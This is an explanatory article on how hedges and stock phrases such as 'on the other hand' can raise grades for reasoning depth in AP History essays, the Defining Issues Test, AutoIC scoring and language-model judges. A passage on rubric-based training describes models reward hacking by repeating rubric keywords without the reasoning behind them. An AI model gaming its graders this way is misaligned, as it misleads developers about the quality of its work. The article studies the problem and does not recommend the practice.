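# How stylistic phrases can inflate rubric scores for reasoning depth

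## What a grade for reasoning depth measures, and which phrases can imitate it

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader applies to a text. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, testing companies score exams with them, and developers of artificial intelligence use them to grade and train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many rubrics include criteria for reasoning depth, meaning how well a text weighs evidence, alternatives and the relations between them. Graders applying these criteria commonly check whether the writer admits uncertainty, considers other views, or recognises that two considerations are in tension. People who reason well do these things and tend to use recognisable phrases when they do, but a writer can also use the phrases without the reasoning. How much that raises a grade is an open question whether the grader is a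 person, essay-scoring software or a language model.

### From criteria to a score

A criterion is one item of a rubric, and in schools and universities it usually has ranked levels. The *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric*, which the Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) designed for use in any discipline, has five criteria with four levels each. One criterion concerns the student's own position. At level 2, the position "acknowledges different sides of an issue". At level 3, the student acknowledges other people's points of view within the position, and at level 4, the student has synthesised those views into it and admits its limits.

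ACT, which runs an American college-admission test, grades essays in four domains. To earn the highest mark in "Ideas and Analysis", a writer must critically engage with multiple perspectives, and the analysis may examine "complexities and tensions". In "Development and Support", top-scoring essays contain qualifications and complications that strengthen the analysis. ACT averages the four domain scores and rounds the result to a mark between 2 and 12, so a gain of two points in one domain raises the average by half a point.

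Rubrics for language models are more often checklists. The grader, usually a language model called a judge, answers yes or no to each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), when every criterion describes something desirable, the score is the total weight of the criteria the text meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a criterion describes a fault, the text earns that criterion's weight by avoiding the fault. The weights are a matter of choice. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, gives a critical criterion a weight of 5, a major one 3 and a minor one 1.

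None of this arithmetic measures reasoning depth directly. A grader can count spelling mistakes on the page but cannot see how a writer or a model weighed the evidence. AAC&U defines critical thinking as "a habit of mind", and its guidance suggests that teachers who want to know how a student evaluated sources, including those left out of the essay, may do better to set an assignment in which students reflect on their own work. *Distinguishing Effective Writing Styles in the PERSUADE Corpus*, by Morris, Crossley and colleagues, calls the quality of writing in general a "complex latent construct", meaning that researchers infer it from features of a text and cannot observe it. They studied 4,170 highly rated essays by secondary-school students, starting from the view that writers can achieve high quality through quite different styles. If that is right, good work does not require any single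 set of phrases.

### Markers, register and substance

A marker is a word or phrase that usually accompanies deep reasoning, but a writer can use one without reasoning deeply.

- A hedge marks uncertainty: "it may be that", "the evidence suggests". The linguist Ken Hyland's definition, which *Epistemic Markers in NS and NNS Academic Writing* (2018) quotes, covers any wording that shows "a lack of complete commitment to the truth" of a statement, or a wish not to express that commitment categorically.
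- A perspective phrase announces another viewpoint: "others would argue", "critics point out".
- A paradox phrase announces a tension or contradiction: "both are true at once", "there is a real tension here".

All three belong to register, the manner in which a writer says something. *Mastering Academic Language* (Uccelli, Dobbs and Scott, 2012) describes a register as the vocabulary, grammar and text organisation typical of a social setting, and includes a cautious stance towards one's own claims in the academic register. Substance consists of the claims, the evidence and the inferences that connect them, which stay the same when the register changes.

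An invented example shows the two coming apart. A family asks whether to repair its old washing machine or replace it. A plain answer might read:

> Repair the machine. The repair costs £120 and a new machine costs £450, so repairing it saves £330.

The next answer has the same substance, with markers added:

> It may be that repairing the machine is the better choice. The repair costs £120 and a new machine costs £450, so repairing it would seem to save £330. Others would argue for a new machine, and there is a real tension between the two options. Both views can be true at once.

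Strictly, this version does contain one extra claim, that some people would prefer a new machine. It gives no reason why they would, and the recommendation rests on the same subtraction as before. A third answer goes deeper and uses hardly any markers:

> Buying a new machine is the better choice. It costs £450 and lasts ten years, which is £45 a year. The £120 repair is cheaper per year only if the old machine runs for more than two years and eight months afterwards. The mechanic who quoted for the repair found worn drum bearings and expects them to fail within two years.

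Here the writer takes the best reason for repairing, the lower price, works out when it would outweigh the reasons against repairing, and checks whether the mechanic's findings meet that condition.

Suppose a judge grades the three answers with a checklist: "gives a recommendation supported by costs" (weight 5), "acknowledges another point of view" (weight 3) and "acknowledges uncertainty" (weight 1). The plain answer meets only the first criterion and scores 5 out of 9, or 0.56. The answer with added markers meets all three and scores 1. The deeper answer could get either score. It will get 0.56 if the judge looks for phrases that announce another viewpoint and a doubt, because it has neither. But a judge that follows the argument will see that the writer weighed the case for repair and relied on an estimate of how long the bearings would last, and can give it full marks.

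All three items on this checklist are presence-based criteria, which a text meets by containing something. The opposite type requires a text to avoid something, such as a false claim. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) classifies a criterion by its wording, so a reader can tell which type it is before looking at any answer. A presence-based criterion can still require quality if its wording includes that requirement, but "Acknowledges another point of view" doesn't include one.

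### Why markers work as evidence until writers aim at them

Graders who notice markers are not necessarily being fooled. Uccelli and colleagues analysed 51 persuasive essays by students in their last year at an American city high school. Teachers scored the essays for overall quality, while researchers who did not know the scores coded the stance markers and organising phrases. Hedges predicted higher scores even after the researchers allowed for the length of the essay and the complexity of its vocabulary and grammar. The sample is small. Because the teachers had read the hedges, the result could also mean that hedging impresses teachers, that better writers hedge more, or both.

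In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate written criteria into short computer programs that score texts without a judge. One of these programs, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, measures argument quality largely by searching for listed words. Its function for how well an argument deals with objections awards up to ten points. It gives three if the text contains two entries from a list that includes "some argue", "on the other hand" and "tradeoff", and two more for two entries from a list of rebuttal words. Since "however" and "but" are on both lists, those two words alone earn five points. Yet on 94 pairs of arguments, the full program chose the one that people preferred 81% of the time, compared with 76% for a language model that gave yes-or-no answers to the original criteria and 90% for a different model that marked on a scale of 1 to 10. The program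 also rewards longer texts, so the listed words don't explain all of its accuracy. Still, they do seem to correlate with quality in arguments that weren't written with the program in mind. Dhole and colleagues warn that writers could learn to trigger the program's checks without meeting their intent.

A constructed calculation makes the danger precise. Suppose that 30% of essays are deep, and that a certain phrase appears in 70% of the deep essays and 20% of the shallow ones. Out of 100 essays, 30 are deep and 21 of those contain the phrase; 70 are shallow and 14 of those contain it. A grader who sees the phrase is therefore looking at one of 35 essays, of which 21 are deep:

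P(deep | phrase) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6

The phrase has doubled the probability that the essay is deep, from 0.3 to 0.6, so it is sensible for a hurried grader to give it some weight. Then shallow writers learn that graders reward the phrase and start to use it as often as deep writers do. Now 49 shallow essays contain it alongside the same 21 deep ones, and the probability falls to 21/70, or 0.3. This was the probability before the grader read the essay, so the phrase no longer helps the grader identify deep essays. A grader who keeps rewarding it will reward 49 shallow essays instead of the previous 14. If shallow writers use the phrase even more than deep writers do, say in 90% of their essays, the probability drops to 0.25 and the phrase becomes a mild sign of shallowness.

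Something similar has happened to other markers of quality. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a cover letter for each job at a click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million applications from before and after the change. Before the tool arrived, a letter tailored to the job advertisement predicted a reply from the employer. Afterwards the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52%. It also declined for letters written without the tool, so applicants who tailored their own letters lost part of their advantage. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories, which are harder to fake. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation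 hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a counterpart to the overshoot. It compares the complexity of scientists' wording, measured by sentence length and syllables per word, with whether their draft papers later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. More complex wording went with a better chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of help from a language model, but a worse chance among papers that did. Referees' scores at a large machine learning conference showed the same reversal. The comparison cannot establish cause, and it depends on software that guesses from abstracts who used a model. Complex wording and tailored letters are also different from hedges and paradox phrases, but the same mechanism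 applies. A marker is informative only while weak writers find it harder to produce, or produce it less often, than strong writers do.

Language models can pick up markers in the same way, without any intention to deceive. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. They usually do this with a reward model, a second model that learns from those preferences to score answers, and train the first model to score higher. A rubric and a judge can supply the score instead. If a phrase raises the score for any reason, training makes the phrase more common. Raising the measured score while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls is called reward hacking. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe a form called surface pattern matching,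 in which a model repeats the rubric's keywords, for instance by stating that it has ensured safety, without doing the work behind them.

### When the phrase is part of the reasoning

A hedge that matches the strength of the evidence is part of a text's substance, which is a good objection to dividing texts into substance and markers at all. "The bearings will fail within two years" and "the bearings may fail within two years" are different claims. If the mechanic is only guessing, the second is accurate, and an editor who cuts "may" as padding makes the answer worse.

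The same goes for an objection that gets an answer. Suppose the third answer about the washing machine continued: "Others would argue that £120 is easier to find this month than £450, and a family with no savings should repair the machine and start putting money aside." The sentence opens with a stock perspective phrase, but it changes the advice for families with no savings. In the second answer, "others would argue for a new machine" gives the family no reason for or against either choice.

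Rubric writers know this difference and try to build it into their criteria. AAC&U's scale runs from acknowledging different sides to synthesising them, so a phrase that only mentions another perspective should get a student no further than the lower levels. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs judges to distinguish "superficial mention" from partial, adequate and strong treatment when they apply criteria about coverage, and to give no credit for confident wording by itself. In principle, then, the second washing-machine answer should gain little from its additions.

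In practice, how much a phrase that only imitates reasoning raises a score depends on whether the grader can tell it from real reasoning. A grader can spot the word "may" at a glance, but to judge whether it is the right word about the bearings, the grader has to know what the mechanic found and roughly how long worn bearings last. To judge whether an objection has really been answered, the grader has to follow the argument to its end.

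## How human-graded tests handle phrases that only sound thoughtful

In College Board's Advanced Placement (AP) exam in United States history, American secondary school students have about an hour to write an essay on seven short historical documents. Scorers, known as readers, can give up to seven points, including one for showing a complex understanding of the question. The scoring guidelines, which appear in *AP United States History Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary Set 2* (2025), allow students to show this understanding anywhere in the essay but require it to be "more than merely a phrase or reference".

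### The complexity point in AP History essays

The 2025 question asked how far economic changes influenced American society between 1865 and 1910. Students could earn the complexity point by explaining several perspectives or causes, by explaining both continuity and change, or by making a relevant connection to another period. In one of College Board's examples, an essay argues that the merging of companies into trusts such as Standard Oil contributed to political change. It then uses two documents to qualify that claim, arguing that the root cause was the changing relationship between workers and owners. This qualification changes the essay's answer and is backed by evidence from the documents.

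The guidelines give examples of failing answers for several of the other points but none for complexity, and companies that coach students have supplied their own. Fiveable's *APUSH DBQ* (2026), a study guide, warns that "Some historians disagree" earns nothing without explanation and evidence. Another Fiveable guide lists "On the other hand, not all reform succeeded", added to the end of a conclusion, as a typical near-miss. As a better example, the first guide offers a counterargument about American expansion overseas that names the Anti-Imperialist League, gives its reason for objecting (expansion betrayed republican principles), and argues that its failure to stop the annexation of the Philippines shows how strong the support for expansion was. These examples fit the rule, but they come from a coaching company and are not rulings by readers.

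College Board published a student essay that is full of balanced phrases but earned no complexity point, scoring four out of seven overall. The student writes that people can appreciate the success of industrial growth "while understanding the issues it brought", and concludes that railroads, industry and unions helped society to prosper "while still creating some issues here and there". According to the commentary, the essay makes no attempt at sophisticated argument or effective use of evidence. The same words appear in the commentary on a two-point essay with hardly any balanced phrases.

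However, the balanced language may have helped the student earn the second point for documents. That point requires an essay to use at least four documents to support an argument, and this essay used exactly four. The student got credit for one of them by arguing that industry had divided the political parties, and the commentary quotes "the issues it brought" as part of that argument.

Another published essay received all seven points. One of its paragraphs opens with "some may say", a stock phrase for introducing another view, but according to the commentary, the essay earned the complexity point by arguing that economic change both improved and harmed society and by using all seven documents.

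Students could not always earn the point by using all seven documents. College Board's *AP History Modified DBQ Rubric* (2020), for that year's modified exam, required them to use evidence to "corroborate, qualify, or modify an argument". It listed five possible ways of doing so, including analysing several variables and considering alternative views. It already required the understanding to be "part of the argument, not merely a phrase or reference".

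The 2025 guidelines keep that rule and most of the older suggestions, and they add routes based on the amount of evidence. An essay can now qualify by using seven documents effectively, even if it uses one or two of them less well, or by explaining how the point of view, purpose, audience or historical situation of at least four documents supports its argument. Two such explanations earn a separate point for "sourcing". Fiveable, which dates the current rubric to May 2024, tells students that planning for these routes "turns complexity into a checklist task".

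Readers can probably count documents more consistently than they can judge nuance. A student also can't reach the count with stock phrases, because each document needs an accurate description and a link to the argument. But an essay could use all seven documents to support a one-sided case and earn the complexity point for thoroughness without weighing any alternative.

Few students earn the complexity point by any route. *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (Green, 2025) gives an average of 0.16 for complexity on this question. Since the point is all or nothing, about 16% of essays earned it, compared with 85% for the thesis point and 38% for sourcing. On another version of the exam, the average was 0.15 (College Board, 2025). Older figures in *AP World History Exam* (College Board, 2021) are less exact because they combine sourcing and complexity. On the main exam date, 2% of students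 earned both points, 15% earned one and 83% earned neither, so between 2% and 17% earned complexity. Those figures are for a different subject and question, so they can't show whether the new routes have made the point easier to earn.

According to College Board, some of the best 2025 essays on the federal government's role in the economy earned the point by describing the growth of liberalism, then using two documents to qualify that account with the rise of a conservative movement. It adds that successful essays rarely relied on using all seven documents, though sourcing four helped. According to College Board's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (2018), many students that year earned the point by showing contradictions between documents and historical events. Readers did not give it to essays that were merely clear, well organised and free of errors. Empty mentions are a problem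 under other criteria too, and Green advises teachers to have students explain why their outside evidence is relevant "rather than just mentioning key terms".

Examiners also encourage some stock phrases. In a 2018 report on AP World History, College Board recommends words such as "whereas", "in contrast to" and "likewise" for short answers, because they make the comparison clear. Some teachers supply a formula for a whole sentence. *About the Exam*, a teacher's web page, gives one for the essay's main claim: "Although X, A + B, therefore Y", where X is the counterargument. The formula may well help a student plan a balanced essay, but it also puts a perspective phrase in the first paragraph whether or not the student returns to X.

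We can't tell from the averages how often readers award the point for a bare phrase. The 84% of essays that did not earn the point include some with token counterarguments and some with none at all, but we don't know how many of each. The 16% that earned it may include essays that a stricter reader would have denied it.

### Meaningless statements in the Defining Issues Test

Test designers can also include impressive-sounding nonsense and see who chooses it. The Defining Issues Test, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to measure moral judgment, partly uses this method. It is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, but test-takers don't have to write arguments.

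Test-takers read a short dilemma, such as whether a father should steal food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. They then read 12 questions that a person might consider in deciding, rate the importance of each from 1 (great) to 5 (none), and rank the top four. The traditional score is the percentage of a person's preferences that go to "postconventional" considerations, which roughly concern the principles on which a society should organise cooperation, rather than personal interests or upholding existing rules.

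Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, defend using a list of ready-made statements partly because they distrust people's explanations of their own moral thinking. They point out that the people in Kohlberg's published interviews talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while those in Carol Gilligan's talked like feminists. They suspect that people who have to explain a moral judgment repeat what they have understood psychologists to be saying, so an interviewer may be scoring borrowed language. A list avoids that problem, but it lets test-takers pick the statements that sound clever.

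To catch people doing this, the designers scattered five meaningless items through the test, written with complex syntax or what Rest and colleagues call "high sounding" verbiage. The sample dilemma in the paper doesn't label them, but one question looks like an example: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Another question on the same list, "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?", is also abstract, but unlike the first, it could help someone decide what the father should do.

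A test-taker gets 4 penalty points for ranking a meaningless item first, 3 for ranking it second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth. Researchers used to discard all of a person's answers if these points totaled 8 or more, but since the second version of the test they do so only if the total is above 10. Someone who ranked a meaningless item first in two dilemmas would have 8 points, enough to fail the old check but not the new one. Doing so in a third dilemma would bring the total to 12 and fail both.

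Three other checks flag rankings that contradict the person's own ratings (a sign of random answering), too many missing answers, and the same rating for almost every item. Rest and colleagues gave both versions of the test to 200 people, from ninth-graders (about 14 years old) to graduate students. Of these, 154 passed the old checks on the old version, and 192 passed the new checks on the new version.

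The totals combine all four checks, so they don't show how many of the 46 people under the old rules were swayed by fine words, or how common choosing by style is. Over 25 years, the check for contradictory rankings had accounted for most of the discarded answers. Still, the designers clearly thought that choosing by style was a real enough risk to justify discarding data.

The old, stricter checks also removed 58% of the ninth-graders but only 8% of the graduate and professional students. The new checks removed 11% of the ninth-graders. When the researchers rescored the old test with the new checks and a new scoring formula, its correlation with level of education rose from 0.62 to 0.68. They suggest that the looser checks helped by keeping more of the youngest people, whose low scores widened the range. If so, the old checks had been discarding many usable answers along with the bogus ones.

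### Random sentences that people rate as profound

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues measured how people respond to impressive-sounding nonsense when nobody has warned them about it. They used websites that combine vague buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first of four studies, 279 undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3, and only 18% gave one below 2.

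The third study added motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and plain statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", for comparison. Its 114 online participants rated these along with 20 vague sentences, half random and half real tweets by the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra that the researchers had picked for their vagueness. The plain statements averaged 1.44, the vague sentences 2.72 and the quotations 3.05, so the vague sentences were about four-fifths of the way from the plain statements to the quotations. The fourth study compared only random sentences with quotations and found a wider gap, 2.29 against 3.13. Participants rated the quotations higher on average, but many still found something profound in the nonsense.

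Participants who did better on reasoning problems tended to rate the vague sentences lower, but it is less clear that they were better at telling those sentences apart from real quotations. Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for the vague sentences from their average for the quotations. This difference correlated with reasoning performance at 0.23 in the third study, but at only 0.10 in the fourth, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

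These participants were students and paid online workers, not trained graders. They judged sentences without a question or surrounding argument, and the instructions told them to think about what each sentence might mean. The scale also made generous ratings easy, because four of its five options were degrees of profundity and none was "meaningless". An AP reader has the question, the documents and an explicit rule, and may be much less swayed by such wording. Still, the study shows that wording can make sentences without substance seem deep, and graders may have to overcome that impression too.

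### What the rule demands of a reader

Scoring the check in the Defining Issues Test takes no judgment, because the designers wrote the five meaningless items themselves and only have to add up their ranks. An AP reader doesn't know in advance which sentences of an essay are empty. When a phrase introduces another view, the reader has to check whether the student explains that view, whether the facts are right, and whether any of it affects the essay's answer. A useful test is to cross out the sentence and see whether the argument changes, since an empty sentence can be removed without affecting it. The reader must also decide how much explanation is enough, because College Board asks for "appropriate elaboration" and sets no minimum.

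All this takes time, and there are many essays to grade. Green's figures of 518,247 students and 3,274 readers come to about 158 students per reader, and every student writes several answers.

Careful readers can also disagree about which claim a passage supports. In the essay that earned full marks, the student writes that "some may say that this age was not a period of great social change". The student supports this with sharecropping, a system that kept many freed Black Americans in debt to their landlords, and the fact that women still could not vote. The official commentary, however, credits the sharecropping passage as an example of negative change, which would make it support for the essay's main claim instead. This didn't affect the score, because the essay earned its complexity point on other grounds. If the point had depended on that paragraph alone, the reader would have had to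 decide which claim the evidence supported before judging whether "some may say" introduced a real counterargument.

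## Scoring complexity by counting phrases

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how many sides of an issue a text recognises and how far it relates them to each other. Psychologists have applied it since the 1970s to diplomatic messages, political speeches, letters and court judgments. It overlaps with what the complexity point in AP History rewards, but since 2014 a program called AutoIC has also been able to calculate it by searching for listed words and phrases. Its developers have published enough of the rules to show how a stock phrase can, in principle, raise a score.

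### How trained people score a text

The score has two components, differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising that an issue has distinct aspects, or that people can see it in different ways. Integration means relating those aspects or views to each other. The Cognitive Complexity Lab, the developers' research group at the University of Montana, illustrates the difference with opinions about broccoli. Someone who says only that broccoli is terrible has one idea about it. Someone who dislikes the texture but likes the flavour has two, which is differentiation. If that person adds that the texture and flavour combine to make eating broccoli a unique experience, the statement also shows some integration.

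Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, summarise the levels in the scoring manual roughly as follows:

| Score | What the scorer has to find |
|---|---|
| 1 | A single view or aspect |
| 2 | Some acknowledgment that views differ |
| 3 | At least two perspectives, stated explicitly |
| 4 | A suggested connection between them |
| 5 | An explicit connection that forms a new perspective |
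| 6 | A high level of integration, short of 7 |
| 7 | An overarching perspective that details how the alternatives are related |

A text can score 3 without being balanced. According to the lab, "broccoli has a terrible texture but a great flavor" scores 3, and so does a complaint that broccoli has a terrible texture and, separately, a terrible flavor. The lab calls the first kind of complexity dialectical, because the speaker considers more than one view, and the second elaborative, because the speaker defends a single view in a complex way.

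Scorers need several weeks of intensive training, after which they can agree closely. *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning*, by Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues, reports agreement of 0.85 among three trained people who scored 100 online comments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But scoring by hand is slow, and the manual's authors doubted that a computer could take over. They warned that the method cannot be reduced to simple rules for counting content.

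### How AutoIC turns phrases into a score

Conway, Conway and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Integrative Complexity*, tried to automate the scoring anyway, because they thought the time it takes to score texts was keeping researchers from using the measure. Expert scorers reviewed words and phrases that might indicate complex or simple thinking and added synonyms. The list now has more than 3,500 root entries. Many stand for a family of words, so the entry for "complex" also covers "complexity" and "complexly".

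AutoIC first divides a document into paragraphs of equal size, each starting with a score of 1. The program then looks for listed phrases from 13 categories, which add different numbers of points depending on how likely their phrases are to accompany complex thinking. The developers' example is "on the other hand", which adds 2 points because people rarely write it without drawing a distinction.

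Differentiation phrases can't take a paragraph above 3, however many it contains. To score higher, it also needs phrases from an integration list, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with". Robertson and colleagues add that AutoIC ignores the integration phrases until the differentiation phrases have brought the paragraph to 3. This follows the logic of the human scale, since nobody can relate two views without recognising both first. The document's score is the average of its paragraphs' scores.

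Now take an invented paragraph that makes one point twice:

> Families need a working washing machine. A working washing machine is something that families need.

If none of these words is on AutoIC's lists, the paragraph keeps its starting score of 1. Then the writer adds a phrase:

> Families need a working washing machine. On the other hand, a working washing machine is something that families need.

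Four words have raised the paragraph's score from 1, the bottom of the scale, to 1 + 2 = 3, the level for texts that state at least two perspectives. A trained person should still give it a 1, because it has no second perspective.

The ceiling limits the damage, since ten more differentiation phrases would leave the paragraph at 3. But other phrases can raise the score above 3. If the writer adds that the family's need "is integrated with" the machine, the sentence contains one of these phrases, even though it doesn't explain any connection between the two.

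### How well the scores match human scores

AutoIC does considerably better on ordinary text than this example suggests. Conway and colleagues compared it with human scorers on more than 1,300 paragraphs from nine sets of texts and found an average correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was 0.41 for material that the developers hadn't used to build the program. Later comparisons found correlations between 0.46 and 0.53.

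A correlation of 0.46 means the program's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.46² = 0.21). Conway and colleagues called the overlap "only modest" and still saw a use for human scorers.

The average correlation was much higher for whole documents, at 0.82, though a later test on counselling sessions gave 0.70. Averaging probably explains much of the increase, because AutoIC will overrate some paragraphs and underrate others, and many of these errors cancel out over a long document.

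Conway and colleagues also checked whether AutoIC was detecting only superficial markers of complexity. Its scores were still related to the human scores after they controlled for such markers, and both the differentiation phrases and the integration phrases contributed to that relationship. This is evidence that the word lists capture some of what trained people look for.

The developers later tried AutoIC on texts that ought to differ in complexity. They scored 14 famous works of philosophy totaling more than 1.4 million words, including Plato's *Republic* and Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. The philosophers averaged 2.60, compared with 2.10 for American presidents' State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for more than 37,000 short essays by members of the public about their beliefs. In a second test, they compared extracts from the philosophers with Donald Trump's side of the three 2016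 presidential debates. AutoIC gave the philosopher the higher score in all 153 comparisons.

The developers say they deliberately chose an easy test, because a program that failed it would have a serious problem. Passing is weaker evidence than failing would be, since philosophical treatises differ from debate answers in almost every way, and a program could tell them apart without measuring complexity very well. AutoIC's published rule also gives the empty paragraph about the washing machine a higher score than the philosophers' average.

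AutoIC did less well when Robertson and colleagues gave it the 30 passages of the official test for human scorers. It matched the official score on 13 passages after they rounded its decimal scores down to whole numbers, which is strict for a program built to give decimals. Their own program, which combines listed words with grammatical features such as the proportion of adjectives, matched the official score on 16. Neither program correctly identified any of the five passages with official scores of 5 or more, the levels at which a text has to connect its perspectives explicitly.

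These levels matter most for reasoning depth. Writers usually signal a second view with a word such as "but" or "however", but they may reconcile two views without using any stock phrase, which leaves little for a word list to count.

### Why good results on ordinary text say little about gaming

Kant, the presidents and the members of the public who wrote about their beliefs weren't writing for AutoIC, so they had nothing to gain from using "on the other hand". Once writers learn that the phrase raises their scores, it can lose its value as evidence, as in the earlier calculation about deep and shallow essays. Correlations from older texts can't show whether this has happened.

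The check for superficial markers doesn't rule out inflated scores either. It shows that AutoIC's agreement with human scorers goes beyond those markers, but in texts where the listed phrases and the thinking mostly occur together. A writer who games the score uses the phrases without the thinking. The high correlation for whole documents could fall first, because it depends on errors in both directions cancelling out. If a writer puts "on the other hand" into every paragraph, all the errors are pushed upwards and averaging can't remove them.

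To measure the problem directly, researchers would have to add phrases to texts without changing the substance, or ask people to raise their scores without thinking any harder.

Simpler word counts are even easier to exploit. Dobbrick and colleagues describe a widely used formula based on LIWC, a commercial dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The formula adds up the percentages of words in seven categories and subtracts those in three others. Tentative words such as "maybe" raise the score, as do "because", "think" and any word of six letters or more. "Perhaps" therefore counts twice, as a tentative word and as a long one. The formula ignores word order and, unlike AutoIC, has no ceiling on the points that such words can add.

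The formula also subtracts points for "but", on the theory that people use it to shut out other views. Robertson and colleagues list "but" as a differentiation word, a sign that the writer has noticed another view. Both readings are plausible because "but" can introduce an objection or dismiss one, and only the rest of the sentence shows which it does.

### The dispute with the measure's founders

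The sharpest early criticism of AutoIC came from people who had helped create the integrative complexity measure. Tetlock, Metz and colleagues responded in the journal that had published AutoIC, with *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues* (2014). The coauthors included Peter Suedfeld, whose laboratory designed the measure in its current form. They asked how researchers should decide, when a program and a human scorer disagree, which one has overestimated or underestimated the text's complexity, and whether a better program could reduce both kinds of error at once.

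Phrase counting overrates the washing-machine paragraph, but it can also underrate a passage. A version of Robertson and colleagues' program that relied on vocabulary alone failed to recognise a passage at level 4 because it contained very few of the expected words. A developer could prevent the first error by giving "on the other hand" fewer points, but then the program would underrate writers who use it to introduce a real second view. Adding more phrases would catch more passages like the one at level 4 but also overrate more empty ones. To reduce both errors, the program needs information besides the presence of the phrase.

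Tetlock and colleagues also asked researchers to separate dialectical from elaborative differentiation, distinguish hierarchical from flexible integration, and set clearer guidelines for taking context into account. A human scorer uses context to see that the second sentence about the washing machine repeats the first.

AutoIC's developers accepted part of this. In a companion paper the same year, Houck, Conway and Gornick presented automatic scores for dialectical and elaborative complexity. The University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity* page now offers these scores free to academic researchers, alongside the original score. The developers also called for tests on groups that ought to differ, and the later comparison between philosophers and politicians was an attempt at such a test.

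Scoring dialectical and elaborative complexity separately addresses the complaint that AutoIC lumped different things together, but both scores still depend on wording. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used both scores to study forecasters, gives "however" as an example of wording that counts toward the dialectical score and "in addition" as an example for the elaborative score. A writer who knows this can choose which kind of complexity to imitate.

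### A complex text need not be a better one

Even a perfect score for integrative complexity would not show whether the reasoning was good. Philip Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson showed this in 1994 by scoring texts from the American debate over slavery, written by prominent figures in the years before the Civil War. Abolitionists scored lower than politicians who would have tolerated slavery in the South but stopped its spread, and lower than those who would have allowed it into new territories. Outright advocates of slavery also scored low.

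The researchers' explanation was that people reason in more complex ways when their values conflict. A politician who wanted both to limit slavery and to preserve the Union had a trade-off to work out. An abolitionist who thought slavery intolerable had much less to balance, but few people today would say that this made the abolitionist's conclusion worse. A grader who gives credit simply for recognizing a tension between values would prefer the compromisers.

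Research on counselling for smokers provides a less dramatic example. AutoIC's developers had human scorers rate passages from counselling sessions. In sessions with smokers who went on to quit, both smoker and counsellor spoke in simpler terms than in sessions with smokers who tried to quit and failed, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When AutoIC scored every paragraph from the sessions, the gap shrank to 0.39. The developers suggest that people sometimes need a single-minded focus to change their habits. The comparison can't show that simple talk helped anyone to quit, since people with an easier decision to make may also talk about it more simply.

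### Language models in place of word lists

A language model can, in principle, detect when the sentence after "on the other hand" adds nothing new. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) tested how well models identify related qualities, including intellectual humility, perspective-taking and the search for a compromise, in accounts of workplace conflicts by 347 adults. The best models agreed with expert human coders more than 80% of the time.

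Karvetski and colleagues tested whether explanations that looked good came with accurate forecasts, a tougher standard than human opinion. They used a forecasting tournament, held between 2011 and 2015, in which people gave probabilities for world events and often explained their reasoning. The outcomes are now known, so the researchers could check the forecasts' accuracy. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score 55,463 explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, including dialectical and elaborative reasoning. It gave each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. A statistical model then combined the scores into one.

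The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.06 for a combination of older tools that included AutoIC's three scores. For averages over many forecasts by the same person, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. The older combination used more than a hundred features, so this comparison doesn't test AutoIC alone. But none of those features, including AutoIC's scores, had a correlation above 0.03 with the accuracy of individual forecasts.

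The results for the patterns that concern uncertainty partly support hedging. Extreme confidence was one of the strongest signs of a poor forecast. The researchers expected "wallowing in uncertainty" to be a bad sign too, but forecasters who did more of it were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.12).

Human readers were not clearly better than the model at judging the explanations. Forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of 5,190 of them, and these ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07, against 0.23 for the model's combined score on the same texts. The ratings correlated much more strongly with length, at 0.62, although longer explanations were no more accurate. But in a second study with different questions, human ratings correlated slightly better with the accuracy of individual forecasts than the model's score did, at 0.19 against 0.16.

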